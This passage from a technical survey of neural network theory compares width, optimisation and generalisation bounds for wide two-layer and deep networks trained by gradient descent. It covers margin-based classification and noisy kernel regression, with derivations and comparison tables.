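If the width is at least 4096D²/γ⁶ and the learning rate η is at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ the training loss, averaged over the first 2D²/(ηε) steps, is at most ε. The square root in the definition of D accounts for the random outputs of the starting network, which training may have to reverse.

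The required width depends on the sample size n, the target loss ε and the failure probability δ only through logarithms. For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ neurons for 1,000 examples and only a third more for a million. For the same increase in n, the n⁶ in the theorem of Du and colleagues would grow by a factor of 10¹⁸. The width depends much more strongly on the margin, growing like γ⁻⁸ because D contains 1/γ. Even at the largest possible margin of 1/2, the theorem requires more than a billion neurons for 1,000 examples.

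For arbitrary labels, the theorem gives a worse width bound than earlier results. If any two inputs are at least θ apart, and each is at least θ from the other's negative, then γ₁² is at least θ/(100n³). The stricter margin γ has the same lower bound, so the width γ⁻⁸ may have to grow like n²⁴. Under the same assumption, the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is at least θ/(100n²), so the width condition n⁶/λ₀⁴ of Du and colleagues grows like n¹⁴.

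### Comparing the iterates with a fixed network

The proof follows the distance between the weights Wₜ after t steps and a fixed reference network W̄ = W₀ + D·U. Here U moves every neuron by at most 1/√m in its separating direction, so the length of U is at most 1. Write ℓ(W) for the average training loss, and ℓₜ(W̄) for the loss of the reference weights when each neuron is active on the same inputs as in Wₜ. One gradient step gives

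‖Wₜ₊₁ − W̄‖² = ‖Wₜ − W̄‖² − 2η∇ℓ(Wₜ)·(Wₜ − W̄) + η²‖∇ℓ(Wₜ)‖².

Doubling all the trained weights doubles the network's output, so the output equals the inner product of its gradient with the weights. Together with the convexity of the logistic loss, this makes ∇ℓ(Wₜ)·(Wₜ − W̄) at least ℓ(Wₜ) − ℓₜ(W̄). In the last term, the steepness of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 or the loss itself, so ‖∇ℓ(Wₜ)‖² ≤ ℓ(Wₜ). For η ≤ 1 the result is

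ηℓ(Wₜ) ≤ ‖Wₜ − W̄‖² − ‖Wₜ₊₁ − W̄‖² + 2ηℓₜ(W̄).

A step that starts from a high loss must therefore bring the weights closer to the reference, unless the reference itself has a high loss. Adding up T steps cancels all the distances except the first and last, and the average training loss is at most

D²/(ηT) + 2 · (average of ℓₜ(W̄)).

If the reference loss stays below ε/4, the total is at most ε after T = 2D²/(ηε) steps, a number that does not involve any eigenvalue of the Gram matrix.

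### Why the neurons barely move

The reference has a small loss under the starting pattern of active neurons. This loss stays small only if few neurons switch on or off, so the proof must show that each neuron stays close to its starting weights. In one step a neuron moves at most ηqₜ/√m, where qₜ is the average steepness of the loss over the training examples. Earlier analyses bounded the sum of the qₜ by a quantity that grows like the square root of the number of steps, so the width they required grows as a power of 1/ε.

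Ji and Telgarsky instead used the idea behind the classical convergence proof for the perceptron, a linear classifier from the 1950s. As long as few neurons have switched, U still separates the data with margin at least 3γ/4, so each step carries the weights at least (3/4)γηqₜ in the direction of U. But the inequality above keeps the weights within √2·D of the reference, so they cannot travel further than (1 + √2)D in that direction. It follows that η Σ qₜ is at most 4D/γ, and no neuron moves further than

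4D/(γ√m).

At the required width this distance is at most γ²/16, and at most a fraction γ²/8 of the neurons start close enough to the boundary to change activation on a given input. These changes can lower the reference's output on an example by at most (γ²/8) · (4D/γ) = γD/2, half of what the separating direction contributes. The distance is of order 1/(γ²√m) and has to stay below order γ², so √m must be at least of order γ⁻⁴, which gives the γ⁻⁸ in the required width.

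Nobody knows whether the network needs such a width. Ji and Telgarsky prove a lower bound for a noisy 2-XOR problem, but it is only of order γ^(−1/2). The bound concerns separating the data with the gradients at initialisation, which a network that leaves the kernel regime may not need to do.

### A slow rate for gradient descent and a fast one for a single pass

To bound test error, Ji and Telgarsky assume that one displacement function v separates the two classes with margin γ on almost every example the distribution can produce. Label noise violates this assumption, because the same input can then occur with either label.

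A misclassified example has a loss with steepness at least 1/2, so the misclassification rate is at most twice the expected steepness. The steepness lies between 0 and 1 and changes slowly with the output, so the Rademacher theorem applies to it. The class of networks in which every neuron moves at most ρ has Rademacher complexity at most ρ√(m/n). With ρ = 4D/(γ√m) that is 4D/(γ√n), and the misclassification rate is at most

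2ε + 16(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/(γ²√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

This is a slow rate of order 1/(γ²√n), for the step with the smallest training loss.

Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once reaches a faster rate by a different route. When the method draws example t, the current weights Wₜ depend only on earlier examples. Given the past, the steepness qₜ on the new example therefore has a mean of exactly Q(Wₜ), the expected steepness on new data. The running sum of the differences Q(Wₜ) − qₜ is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. Because qₜ lies between 0 and 1, the variance of each difference is at most Q(Wₜ), so the sum fluctuates little when the errors are small. Bernstein's inequality for martingales uses this variance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

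Σ (Q(Wₜ) − qₜ) ≤ 0.72 Σ Q(Wₜ) + ln(1/δ),

and moving the first term on the right to the left gives

Σ Q(Wₜ) ≤ 4 Σ qₜ + 4 ln(1/δ).

The comparison with the reference network also bounds Σ qₜ by 2D²/η when training uses one example at a time. Dividing by n gives a misclassification rate of order 1/(γ²n), averaged over the n networks produced during training. The proof doesn't need Rademacher complexity because it tests the weights only on examples that haven't yet influenced them. A concentration inequality that didn't use the variance would allow fluctuations of order √n in the sum, giving only the slow 1/√n rate.

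For γ = 0.1 and a misclassification rate of ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the required sample sizes are as follows.

| Training method and proof | Test error | Examples needed | For γ = ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent, Rademacher theorem | 1/(γ²√n) | 1/(γ⁴ε²) | 1,000,000 |
| Gradient descent, smooth-loss argument | 1/(γ⁴n) | 1/(γ⁴ε) | 100,000 |
| One pass of stochastic gradient descent | 1/(γ²n) | 1/(γ²ε) | 1,000 |

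Ji and Telgarsky mention the middle row in a remark and leave a clean proof open. The constants are large, so with δ = 0.05 the explicit bounds require about 64 billion examples for the first row and about 40 million for the last, though the ratio between them is still more than 1,000.

### Replacing one example

Gradient descent looks worse than a single pass in the table because of how the results were proved. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, proved the rate 1/(γ²n) for gradient descent on two-layer networks with smooth activations, such as tanh or softplus (a rounded ReLU).

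They use algorithmic stability. If replacing any single training example barely changes the final weights, the network's loss on a training example is close to its loss on an unseen one, so the training and test losses are close.

This is easy to check in a convex problem. A small gradient step on the same data never moves two sets of weights further apart, so only the replaced example can separate the two runs. That example has weight 1/n in each step, and the gradient of its loss is at most a constant times the loss. Averaged over the choice of example, the runs are at most about (η/n) · Σ ℓ(Wₜ) apart. As in the previous argument, η Σ ℓ(Wₜ) is at most of order D², where D is now the distance from the start to a network with loss 1/T. With a margin γ, this distance is of order ln(T)/γ, so the gap between test and training loss is of order ln²(T)/(γ²n).

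Taheri and Thrampoulidis proved that a network's training loss becomes nearly convex as it falls. The smallest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives is at least −c·ℓ(W)/√m, where c depends on the activation and the length of the inputs. They call this property self-bounded weak convexity. Because the loss is not exactly convex, the distance between two runs can grow by a factor of roughly 1 + cηℓ(Wₜ)/√m per step. Over training these factors multiply to at most about e^(cD²/√m), which stays bounded if the width m is of order D⁴, or ln⁴(T)/γ⁴. Earlier stability proofs used a lower bound of −c/√m, which does not improve as the loss falls, so the exponent grows with the number of steps and the width has to grow like a power of n.

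After about n steps the training loss is also of order 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms, so the test loss is too. The proof excludes the ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero. It also bounds only the average test loss over training sets, so an average of 0.001 would allow a loss of 0.1 on one training set in a hundred.

### Separating the neurons that may switch

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, removed both restrictions with a sharper Rademacher argument. The class that Ji and Telgarsky use lets every neuron move the maximum distance at once, so the total displacement could reach 4D/γ. But comparison with the reference network shows that the weights stay within about D of it, so Ji and Telgarsky's complexity bound is too large by a factor of order 1/γ.

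Lei and colleagues impose both limits. The weights as a whole stay within order D of the reference, and each neuron stays within order D²/√m of its start, where D is again of order ln(T)/γ. They then divide the pairs of a neuron and a training input into two groups:

- In most pairs the neuron starts too far from the boundary to switch on that input. Its output is linear in its weights, so the limit on the total distance applies, and these pairs contribute about D/√n to the complexity.
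- In the remaining pairs the neuron may switch. They are a small share of the total, of order D²/√m, so the cruder limit on each neuron is enough. They contribute about D³/(m^(1/4)√n).

Once m reaches D⁸, the second contribution is no larger than the first, and the complexity is of order 1/(γ√n) instead of 1/(γ²√n). The smooth-loss argument squares the complexity, which gives a test loss of order 1/(γ²n) instead of 1/(γ⁴n). This bound holds with high probability for the test loss averaged over the training steps, when the number of steps times the learning rate equals n.

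The required width is again of order γ⁻⁸, now with the eighth power of a logarithm. For γ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 1, the explicit condition requires about 10¹⁹ neurons, more than 10,000 times as many as Ji and Telgarsky's, but the result improves on theirs in the number of examples required.

The theorem also covers other losses whose slope is at most a constant times their value, and applying it does not always require a kernel. For linearly separable data, Lei and colleagues construct the reference network explicitly. They move each neuron by αu/√m if its output weight is positive and by −αu/√m if it is negative, where u is the separating direction and α = 4 ln(1/ε)/γ₀. If the width is at least 64 ln(n/δ)/γ₀², this network has a training loss of at most ε with high probability.

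### Why the rate can hardly improve

Lei and colleagues call the rate almost optimal based on work by Shamir and by Schliserman and Koren on gradient methods for separable data. A direct argument leads to the same conclusion for any learning method.

Take k perpendicular inputs with arbitrary labels, and let v(w) be 1/√k times the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the inputs on which w is active. Its length is at most 1, and it separates the inputs with margin γ = 1/(2√k), so k = 1/(4γ²). Let one input occur with probability 1 − 4ε, and let the other k − 1 share the remaining 4ε equally. A sample of n examples contains on average at most 4εn of these rare inputs, so if n is at most (k − 1)/(8ε), on average at least half of them are missing from the sample. When the labels are random signs, any method misclassifies a missing input half the time, so its average error rate is at least 4ε · ½ · ½ = ε.

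Any method therefore needs more than about 1/(32γ²ε) examples in the worst case, which matches 1/(γ²ε) apart from the constant and the logarithms. The difference in constants is large. For γ = ε = 0.1, this lower limit is about 30 examples, while the explicit bound for a single pass requires 40 million.

### Deep networks and random features

In a network with L > 1 trained layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2ᴸ. Ji and Telgarsky's inequality relies on the output being equal to the inner product of its gradient with the weights. This identity fails for such networks, so proofs for deep networks have to rely on the network being approximately linear near the initial weights.

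Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, compared a deep ReLU network with its linear approximation at the random starting weights, evaluated at all weights within a distance R of the start. They called the resulting functions neural tangent random features. For a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, their bound on the expected error rate is the best training loss in this class, up to a constant, plus a term of order LR/√n. A distance of R = √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is enough to fit the labels, where H is now the Gram matrix of the deep network. The error is then of order

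L√(yᵀH⁻¹y/n),

which is the leading term of Arora and colleagues' bound multiplied by the depth. The width has to grow like n⁷. Under a margin assumption, by Ji and Telgarsky's account, Cao and Gu's result requires of order 1/ε¹⁴ neurons and 1/ε² examples.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, brought the logarithmic dependence on n to deep networks. With a margin γ and a width of order L²²/γ⁸, gradient descent reaches a training loss of at most three times the best loss in the random-feature class. Their test bound is the smaller of two expressions:

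4ᴸL²√m/(γ√n) and L^(3/2)/(γ√n) + L^(11/3)/(m^(1/6)γ^(4/3)).

The first increases with the width m, and at the smallest permitted width it is 4ᴸL¹³/(γ⁵√n), which is exponential in the depth. The second has a term that shrinks only like m^(−1/6) and stays above the other term until m reaches L¹³n³/γ². The bound therefore depends mildly on the depth only when the width grows like n³, and its rate is slow in either case.

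### Fast rates for deep networks

Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, proved the fast rate for deep networks with smooth activations. Their comparison point can be any weights with a small training loss. If these lie at distance D from the initial weights, a network of depth L and width of order D^(6L+4) is guaranteed a training loss of order D²/(ηT) after T steps of size η. For data with margin γ, the test error is of order e^(O(L))/(γ²n). Because the depth appears in the exponent, the required width is already of order 10²² for three layers and γ = 0.1.

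For deep ReLU networks, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, proved a test loss of order L⁶/(γ²n), which is polynomial in the depth. Their starting point is a bound on how far the network deviates from linearity when the weights stay within D of the start:

deviation ≤ L^(8/3)D^(4/3)/m^(1/6), up to logarithms.

Keeping the deviation below a constant requires a width of L¹⁶D⁸. Since D is of order 1/γ, the width is of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, a factor of L⁶ smaller than Chen and colleagues need. At this width, gradient descent reaches a small training loss.

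The factor L⁶ in the test loss comes mainly from the largest loss any network in the class can have on any input, which the smooth-loss theorem also requires. The usual estimate multiplies by a constant at each layer, so it grows exponentially with L. Li and colleagues avoid this by controlling the network simultaneously at every point of a fine grid on the sphere of possible inputs, then extending the estimate to the inputs in between. The number of grid points is exponential in the depth and in the input dimension d, but it enters the width condition only through its logarithm. The resulting bound on how much the outputs can vary grows like L².

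A polynomial factor in the depth L can be larger than an exponential one when the network is shallow. If the exponential factor were 4ᴸ, as in Chen and colleagues' bound, L⁶ would be larger at every depth from 2 to 9, and both would be about a million at depth 10. At 50 layers, L⁶ is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ and 4ᴸ is about 10³⁰.

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of this result, a width of order L¹⁶d/γ⁸ is enough for the fast test rate. The revised version requires n³ times that width and leaves a logarithmic dependence on n as an open problem. The extra factor is consistent with the formula for the deviation, because m^(−1/6) falls below 1/√n only when m exceeds n³. In shallow networks, separating the neurons that may switch from those that can't avoids this extra factor. In a deep network, however, the inputs to each layer also change during training, and Li and colleagues found that this approach does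 not carry over directly.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Every row except the first assumes a margin γ.

| Result | Network and training | Width | Test bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and Gu | L layers, ReLU, one pass | n⁷ | L√(yᵀH⁻¹y/n) |
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU, gradient descent | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Ji and Telgarsky | two-layer ReLU, one pass | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
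| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | two-layer smooth, gradient descent | 1/γ⁴ | 1/(γ²n), on average over samples |
| Lei and colleagues | two-layer ReLU, gradient descent | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Chen and colleagues | L layers, ReLU, gradient descent | L²²/γ⁸ | 4ᴸL²√m/(γ√n), or L^(3/2)/(γ√n) if m ≥ L¹³n³/γ² |
| Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar | L layers, smooth, gradient descent | 1/γ^(6L+4) | e^(O(L))/(γ²n) |
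| Li and colleagues | L layers, ReLU, gradient descent | n³L¹⁶d/γ⁸ | L⁶/(γ²n) |

None of the deep results gives a reason to prefer a deep network. Depth only worsens the bounds unless it also increases the margin, and the theorems take the margin as given. The setting of Li and colleagues leaves little room for such an increase. Like Su and Yang, they pair up neurons so that the network's output starts at zero. They do this in the last hidden layer, and prove that the gradients for all earlier layers then vanish at the start. The margin therefore depends only on the gradients of the last hidden layer, and to first order the earlier layers act as a fixed random transformation of the input. Their two experiments used a noisy 2-XOR problem and two-layer networks with 128 neurons. One varied the sample size and the other the input dimension, which affects the margin. The test error followed the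 predicted dependence in both, but because the depth was fixed, neither could test the factor L⁶.

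## Noisy regression with early stopping or averaging

A margin rules out label noise, which most measured data contain. Suppose each label is yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where the errors ξᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². If training fits these labels exactly, the label complexity grows in proportion to the sample size n, and a bound based on it does not fall to zero. Stopping training before the network fits the noise still allows it to get arbitrarily close to f* as n grows. Its squared distance to f*, averaged over new inputs, generally falls more slowly than 1/n, and the exponent of n depends on the smoothness of the target and the eigenvalues of the kernel.

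### Why noise slows learning

If the target is an unknown constant, the average of the n labels estimates it with expected squared error σ²/n. If the target is a combination of D known functions, least squares estimates D coefficients from the same labels, and the expected squared error is about σ²D/n.

A kernel usually has infinitely many eigenfunctions. An estimate that uses only the first D misses the rest of the target, and increasing D adds noise. The best D therefore grows with n, so σ²D/n falls more slowly than 1/n. The rate reaches 1/n only if D can stay fixed, for example when the kernel has finitely many nonzero eigenvalues.

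### How stopping and averaging limit the norm

In gradient descent, the training time plays the role of D. The earlier formula for the residual of the linear model shows how, now with the learning rate η applied to half the average squared error. Let λ̂ᵢ be the eigenvalues of H/n and vᵢ the eigenvectors. After T steps, the model has fitted a share

1 − (1 − ηλ̂ᵢ)ᵀ

of the labels' component along vᵢ. This share is close to 1 if λ̂ᵢ is well above 1/(ηT), and about ηTλ̂ᵢ if λ̂ᵢ is well below it. Stopping after T steps therefore has nearly the same effect as keeping only the directions with eigenvalues above 1/(ηT).

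It also keeps the norm small. The noise adds, on average, σ² times the squared share divided by nλ̂ᵢ to the squared norm for each direction. The share is at most ηTλ̂ᵢ and the eigenvalues λ̂ᵢ add up to 1/2, so the total is at most

σ²(ηT)²/(2n).

For 10,000 examples and ηT = 100 this is σ²/2. An exact fit would add at least 2σ²n, or 20,000σ².

Averaging the weights over all steps has a similar effect to early stopping, because the average fits about half as much of a weak component as the final weights do. In stochastic gradient descent, averaging also reduces the noise from the most recent examples. If the target is a constant and each step moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the next label, the variance of the last estimate settles at about 0.053σ², however many steps follow. The average over 1,000 steps has a variance of about 0.001σ².

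### Source and capacity conditions

The source and capacity conditions from the noise-free case also determine the rate with noise. Papers on noisy regression usually write the source condition with β = s/2, so a target Σ cⱼψⱼ satisfies it if

Σ cⱼ²/λⱼ^(2β) ≤ B².

A target with kernel norm at most B satisfies the source condition with β = 1/2, and a β below 1/2 also allows targets outside the kernel's space.

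The capacity condition takes a more general form here. It requires the effective dimension

N(λ) = Σ λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ)

to be at most a constant times λ^(−p) for every λ > 0, with p between 0 and 1. (Many papers call this exponent γ, which is also the usual symbol for the margin.) Each eigenvalue above λ adds at least 1/2 to N(λ), so N(λ) roughly counts the eigenvalues above λ. Eigenvalues that fall like j^(−t), as in the noise-free theorem, give p = 1/t. The case p = 1 holds for every kernel whose eigenvalues have a finite sum, and p = 0 for kernels with finitely many nonzero eigenvalues.

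An estimate that keeps the directions with eigenvalues above λ misses at most B²λ^(2β) of the target's mean square, which is the squared bias. Its variance is of order σ²λ^(−p)/n, because it estimates about λ^(−p) coefficients. The two are equal at

λ = (σ²/(B²n))^(1/(2β+p)),

and both are then of order

n^(−2β/(2β+p)).

Gradient descent reaches this balance if ηT = 1/λ, so the training time should grow like n^(1/(2β+p)). Theorems usually require ηT to stay below n divided by a logarithm, which is why they assume 2β + p > 1.

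No method can have a better exponent on all targets that satisfy the source condition. If a target's coefficients on the first D eigenfunctions are σ/√n with random signs, the n noisy labels determine each coefficient only to within about σ/√n. Any method therefore gets a fixed fraction of the signs wrong and has an error of order σ²D/n. If λⱼ = j^(−1/p), the source condition allows such a target as long as D is at most of order n^(p/(2β+p)), and for the largest such D the error is again of order n^(−2β/(2β+p)). Statisticians call a rate that matches such a lower bound minimax optimal.

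### The ReLU kernel on a sphere

For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the two-layer ReLU kernel with bias terms fall like j^(−d/(d−1)), so p = (d − 1)/d. A target of finite kernel norm has β = 1/2, and the exponent is

1/(1 + (d − 1)/d) = d/(2d − 1).

The table sets σ, B and all constants to 1 and compares this case with the smoother targets at β = 1.

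| Dimension d | Exponent, β = 1/2 | Error at n = 10,000 | Exponent, β = 1 | Error at n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.0040 | 0.750 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.0078 | 0.690 | 0.0017 |
| 784 | 0.500 | 0.0100 | 0.667 | 0.0021 |

Without noise, the exponent for d = 3 and β = 1/2 is 1.5, which would give an error of 0.000001. The noise variance σ² enters with the same exponent as 1/n. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1 therefore divides the first error in the table by 16.

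The exponent hardly changes between 10 and 784 dimensions, but the assumption that the target has a finite kernel norm becomes much stricter. On the sphere, this kernel's norm is finite only for functions with about d/2 square-integrable derivatives, or about five in 10 dimensions and 392 in 784.

### One averaged pass through the data

These rates are classical for kernel methods. Nitanda and Suzuki (2020), in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, proved them for a two-layer neural network with a smooth activation. They train both layers and the bias terms by stochastic gradient descent, using each example once and adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the initial weights. The final network uses the average of the weights over all training steps.

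Their bound on the expected squared error contains the squared bias λ^(2β)B², a variance of order N(λ)/n, some smaller optimisation terms and an error ε from the finite width. The best penalty is λ = n^(−1/(2β+p)), the same cut-off as in the balance above. The theorem covers β between 1/2 and 1. The upper limit is typical of a penalty, because a penalty shrinks each component by a fixed factor however long training lasts, so the squared bias cannot fall faster than λ². Early stopping has no such limit, because each further step reduces the unfitted part of a strong component.

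Earlier work had shown that a wide network stays close to its kernel method on the training inputs, or at any one input with high probability. Neither is enough to bound the average error on new data, because the network could still deviate on a different set of inputs for each random initialisation. Nitanda and Suzuki proved closeness at all inputs simultaneously, without using the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. Their proof requires a width that grows exponentially with n, and they say that reducing it was not their focus.

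Their experiments show that how fast test error falls depends on how the target lines up with the eigenfunctions of the kernel in use. The kernel of a network with both layers trained is the sum of a kernel for the output weights and a kernel for the input weights. For inputs on a circle, they built targets from leading eigenfunctions of one of these kernels or of the sum, and trained the output layer, the input layer or both. Test error fell fastest when they trained the layer that matched the target or both layers, and much more slowly when they trained only the other layer.

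### Gradient descent on two-layer networks

Full gradient descent can reach the same rates at a far smaller width. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, summarise a 2024 result by Nguyen and Mücke for two-layer networks with smooth activations. It covers every β > 0 with 2β + p > 1, and the width has to be of order

d⁵ · n^(max(2β, 3 − 4β)/(2β+p)).

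For targets of finite norm, the exponent of n never exceeds 1. With β = 1/2, d = 3 and 10,000 examples, the formula gives about 61,000 neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. In ten dimensions it gives about 13 million, mostly because of the factor d⁵.

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021) replaced the assumption of finite kernel norm with a more familiar one, that the target is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs. They proved a squared error of order n^(−2/(2+d)) for two-layer ReLU networks. Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, point out that this rate holds only for exact labels. With label noise of variance σ², the bound becomes σ² + O(n^(−2/(2+d))), so it never falls below σ². The rate also slows quickly as d grows. In ten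 dimensions, n^(−2/12) reaches 0.01 only at 10¹² examples, whereas a target of finite kernel norm has an error of about 0.008 at 10,000. However, the Lipschitz assumption is much weaker in ten dimensions, since it requires only one derivative, while a finite kernel norm requires five.

Yang and Li keep the kernel norm but drop the assumptions on where the inputs come from, apart from requiring them to be bounded. This matters because the eigenvalues of a kernel depend on the input distribution, and earlier proofs relied on special distributions to work them out. Their bound instead uses the critical radius εₙ, the smallest ε for which

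(1/n) Σ min(λⱼ, ε²) ≤ ε⁴/σ².

If D eigenvalues lie above ε² and the rest add little, the left side is about Dε²/n. Solving for ε² then gives σ²D/n, the familiar variance. Yang and Li proved that gradient descent with a constant learning rate, stopped after order εₙ⁻² steps, has a squared error of order εₙ². The stopping rule uses only the eigenvalues of H/n and the noise level σ, so it requires no separate validation data, but it does require knowing or estimating σ.

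Since the eigenvalues have a finite sum, εₙ² is at most σ√(Σλⱼ/n). Every bounded input distribution therefore gives at least the slow rate 1/√n, and faster eigenvalue decay gives a faster rate. For inputs of length 1 and the kernel with bias terms, the sum is 1, so 10,000 examples with σ = 1 guarantee an error of order 0.01.

Yang (2025), in *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, proves the same kind of result for inputs anywhere on the unit sphere, with n^(−d/(2d−1)) as the special case for evenly spread inputs. The proof writes the network at every step as a function of bounded kernel norm plus an error that is small at every input. It then bounds the Rademacher complexity of only the functions close to the target, the same idea Srebro and colleagues used to get their fast rate. In both papers the required width depends only on d and εₙ,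 not on the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. Yang and Li need a width of order d^(5/2)/εₙ²⁵, which for evenly spread inputs in ten dimensions is about n^6.6.

Other proofs already use these bounds. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which one regression depends on the solution of another. Both regressions use two-layer ReLU networks with early stopping, and the slower of their two rates determines the method's statistical error.

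### Four comparisons for a deep network

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the rate n^(−2β/(2β+p)), up to logarithmic factors, for ReLU networks with L hidden layers. The starting weights are paired as in the classification result of Li and colleagues, so again only the last hidden layer contributes to the kernel at the start. Training stops when ηT is of order n^(1/(2β+p)).

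The proof goes from the trained network to the target through three intermediate predictors. The first is the network's linear approximation at the trained weights. The second and third come from gradient descent, the second with the kernel of the random finite network and the third with the deterministic kernel of an infinitely wide network. Both kernel methods use the same training data and number of steps. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

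| Comparison | Bound on the squared difference |
| --- | --- |
| Trained network and its linear approximation | L^(14/3)(ηT)^(4/3)/m^(1/3) |
| Linear approximation and the finite network's kernel method | L^(14/3)(ηT)^(7/3)/m^(1/3) |
| Finite-width and infinite-width kernel methods | L(ηT)⁴/m^(1/3) |
| Infinite-width kernel method and the target | (ηT)ᵖ/n + (ηT)^(−2β) |

The last row gives the classical variance and bias, which do not depend on width. The difficult comparison was between the finite network's kernel and the infinite-width kernel. Earlier proofs for two-layer networks worked entirely with the finite network's kernel, and had to show that its effective dimension matches that of the infinite-width kernel. In a two-layer network, the finite network's kernel is an average of independent random kernels, one for each neuron, so standard results on averages apply. This independence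 is lost in a deep network, because all neurons in the last hidden layer receive the same random output from the layers below.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the effective dimension of the random kernel. They show that if two kernels differ by at most Δ at every pair of inputs, the two gradient descent predictors differ by at most order (ηT)²Δ at every input. One factor of ηT arises because the predictor after T steps is a sum of kernel functions whose coefficients add up to at most order ηT. The other arises because the predictors' errors on the training data also come to differ, which changes every later step. For a deep ReLU network, Δ is of order √L/m^(1/6), and squaring the bound on the difference between the predictors gives the bound in the table.

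This route is simple but demands a very wide network. The differences that depend on the width are at most of order L^(14/3)(ηT)⁴/m^(1/3). For them to stay below n^(−2β/(2β+p)), the width m has to be at least

L¹⁴ · n^((6β+12)/(2β+p)).

A second condition, of order L²²d³n^(7/(2β+p)), keeps the weights in the region where the estimates hold.

### From exponential to polynomial in the depth

An earlier proof for deep ReLU regression required a width exponential in the number of layers because it used the usual layer-by-layer estimate. Some classification proofs had polynomial estimates, but these held only for the finitely many training inputs.

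Zhou and colleagues extended the polynomial estimates to the whole sphere with two counting arguments. They control the size of each layer's output with a fine grid of inputs, as Li and colleagues do for classification, which increases the required width by a factor of only about dL. The matrices that carry gradients backwards through the layers depend on the input only through the pattern of active neurons, so it is enough to check one input for each of the at most m^(dL) patterns that occur on the sphere.

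The required widths are still far larger than those of any real network. For three layers, β = 1/2 and p = 2/3, the value for evenly spread inputs in three dimensions, the width condition is L¹⁴n⁹. With these values and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem also requires a sample size of at least about 2.7 billion, at which n⁹ is more than 10⁸⁴. The theorem shows that depth does not prevent the optimal rate, but its quantitative conditions do not cover networks that people train.

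Zhou and colleagues describe their rates as the first minimax-optimal ones for deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, but the optimal rate for deep networks isn't entirely new. Yang and Li list a 2022 result by Suh and colleagues with the rate n^(−d/(2d−1)) for deep networks trained on evenly spread inputs with a penalty, which needs a width of order L²⁰n²⁴. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues needs a smaller width and allows general source and capacity exponents.

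### Stochastic gradients without averaging

The same theorem covers stochastic gradient descent that draws one training example at random per step and returns the last weights. Without averaging, the noise in recent examples adds an error of order η. The learning rate must therefore be of order n^(−2β/(2β+p)), and the number of steps rises to n^((2β+1)/(2β+p)), which keeps ηT the same as before up to logarithmic factors.

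Stochastic gradient descent takes smaller steps but computes fewer gradients in total, because each step uses a single example. With β = 1/2, p = 2/3 and 10,000 examples, full gradient descent takes about 250 steps and computes 2.5 million gradients. Stochastic gradient descent takes about 63,000 steps with one gradient each, or roughly six passes through the data. These figures omit constants and logarithms.

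### Deep networks with smooth activations

The companion paper by Zhou and colleagues treats smooth activations such as tanh, for which the finite network's kernel is much closer to its limit. The difference Δ shrinks like m^(−1/2) instead of m^(−1/6), and so does the deviation from linearity, because a smooth network has bounded second derivatives near its starting weights. The squared distance between the trained network and the infinite-width kernel method is of order

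Cᴸd(ηT)⁴/m,

where C depends on the activation. The width then needs to be only of order Cᴸd·n^((2β+4)/(2β+p)), or n³ instead of n⁹ in the three-dimensional example. The dependence on depth, however, is exponential again, and it also appears as a factor in the error bound itself. The authors name better dependence on depth as an open problem.

They tested the approximation on inputs from a sphere in five dimensions and a quadratic target, with networks of 64 to 512 neurons per layer and five runs each. Wider networks stayed closer to the kernel method throughout training, moved less from their starting weights and had test errors closer to the kernel's. This supports the approximation at widths far below those in the theorem. The experiment doesn't test the exponent of n, since it varied the width and not the sample size.

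The table compares the results for evenly spread inputs in ten dimensions and a target of finite norm, where the optimal error is of order n^(−0.53). The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Network | Training | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nitanda and Suzuki | two layers, smooth | one averaged pass, penalty n^(−0.53) | exponential in n |
| Nguyen and Mücke | two layers, smooth | gradient descent | d⁵n^0.53 |
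| Yang and Li | two layers, ReLU | n^0.53 steps of gradient descent | d^2.5 n^6.6 |
| Suh and colleagues | L layers, ReLU | gradient descent with a penalty | L²⁰n²⁴ |
| Zhou and colleagues | L layers, ReLU | n^0.53 steps of gradient descent | L¹⁴n^7.9 |
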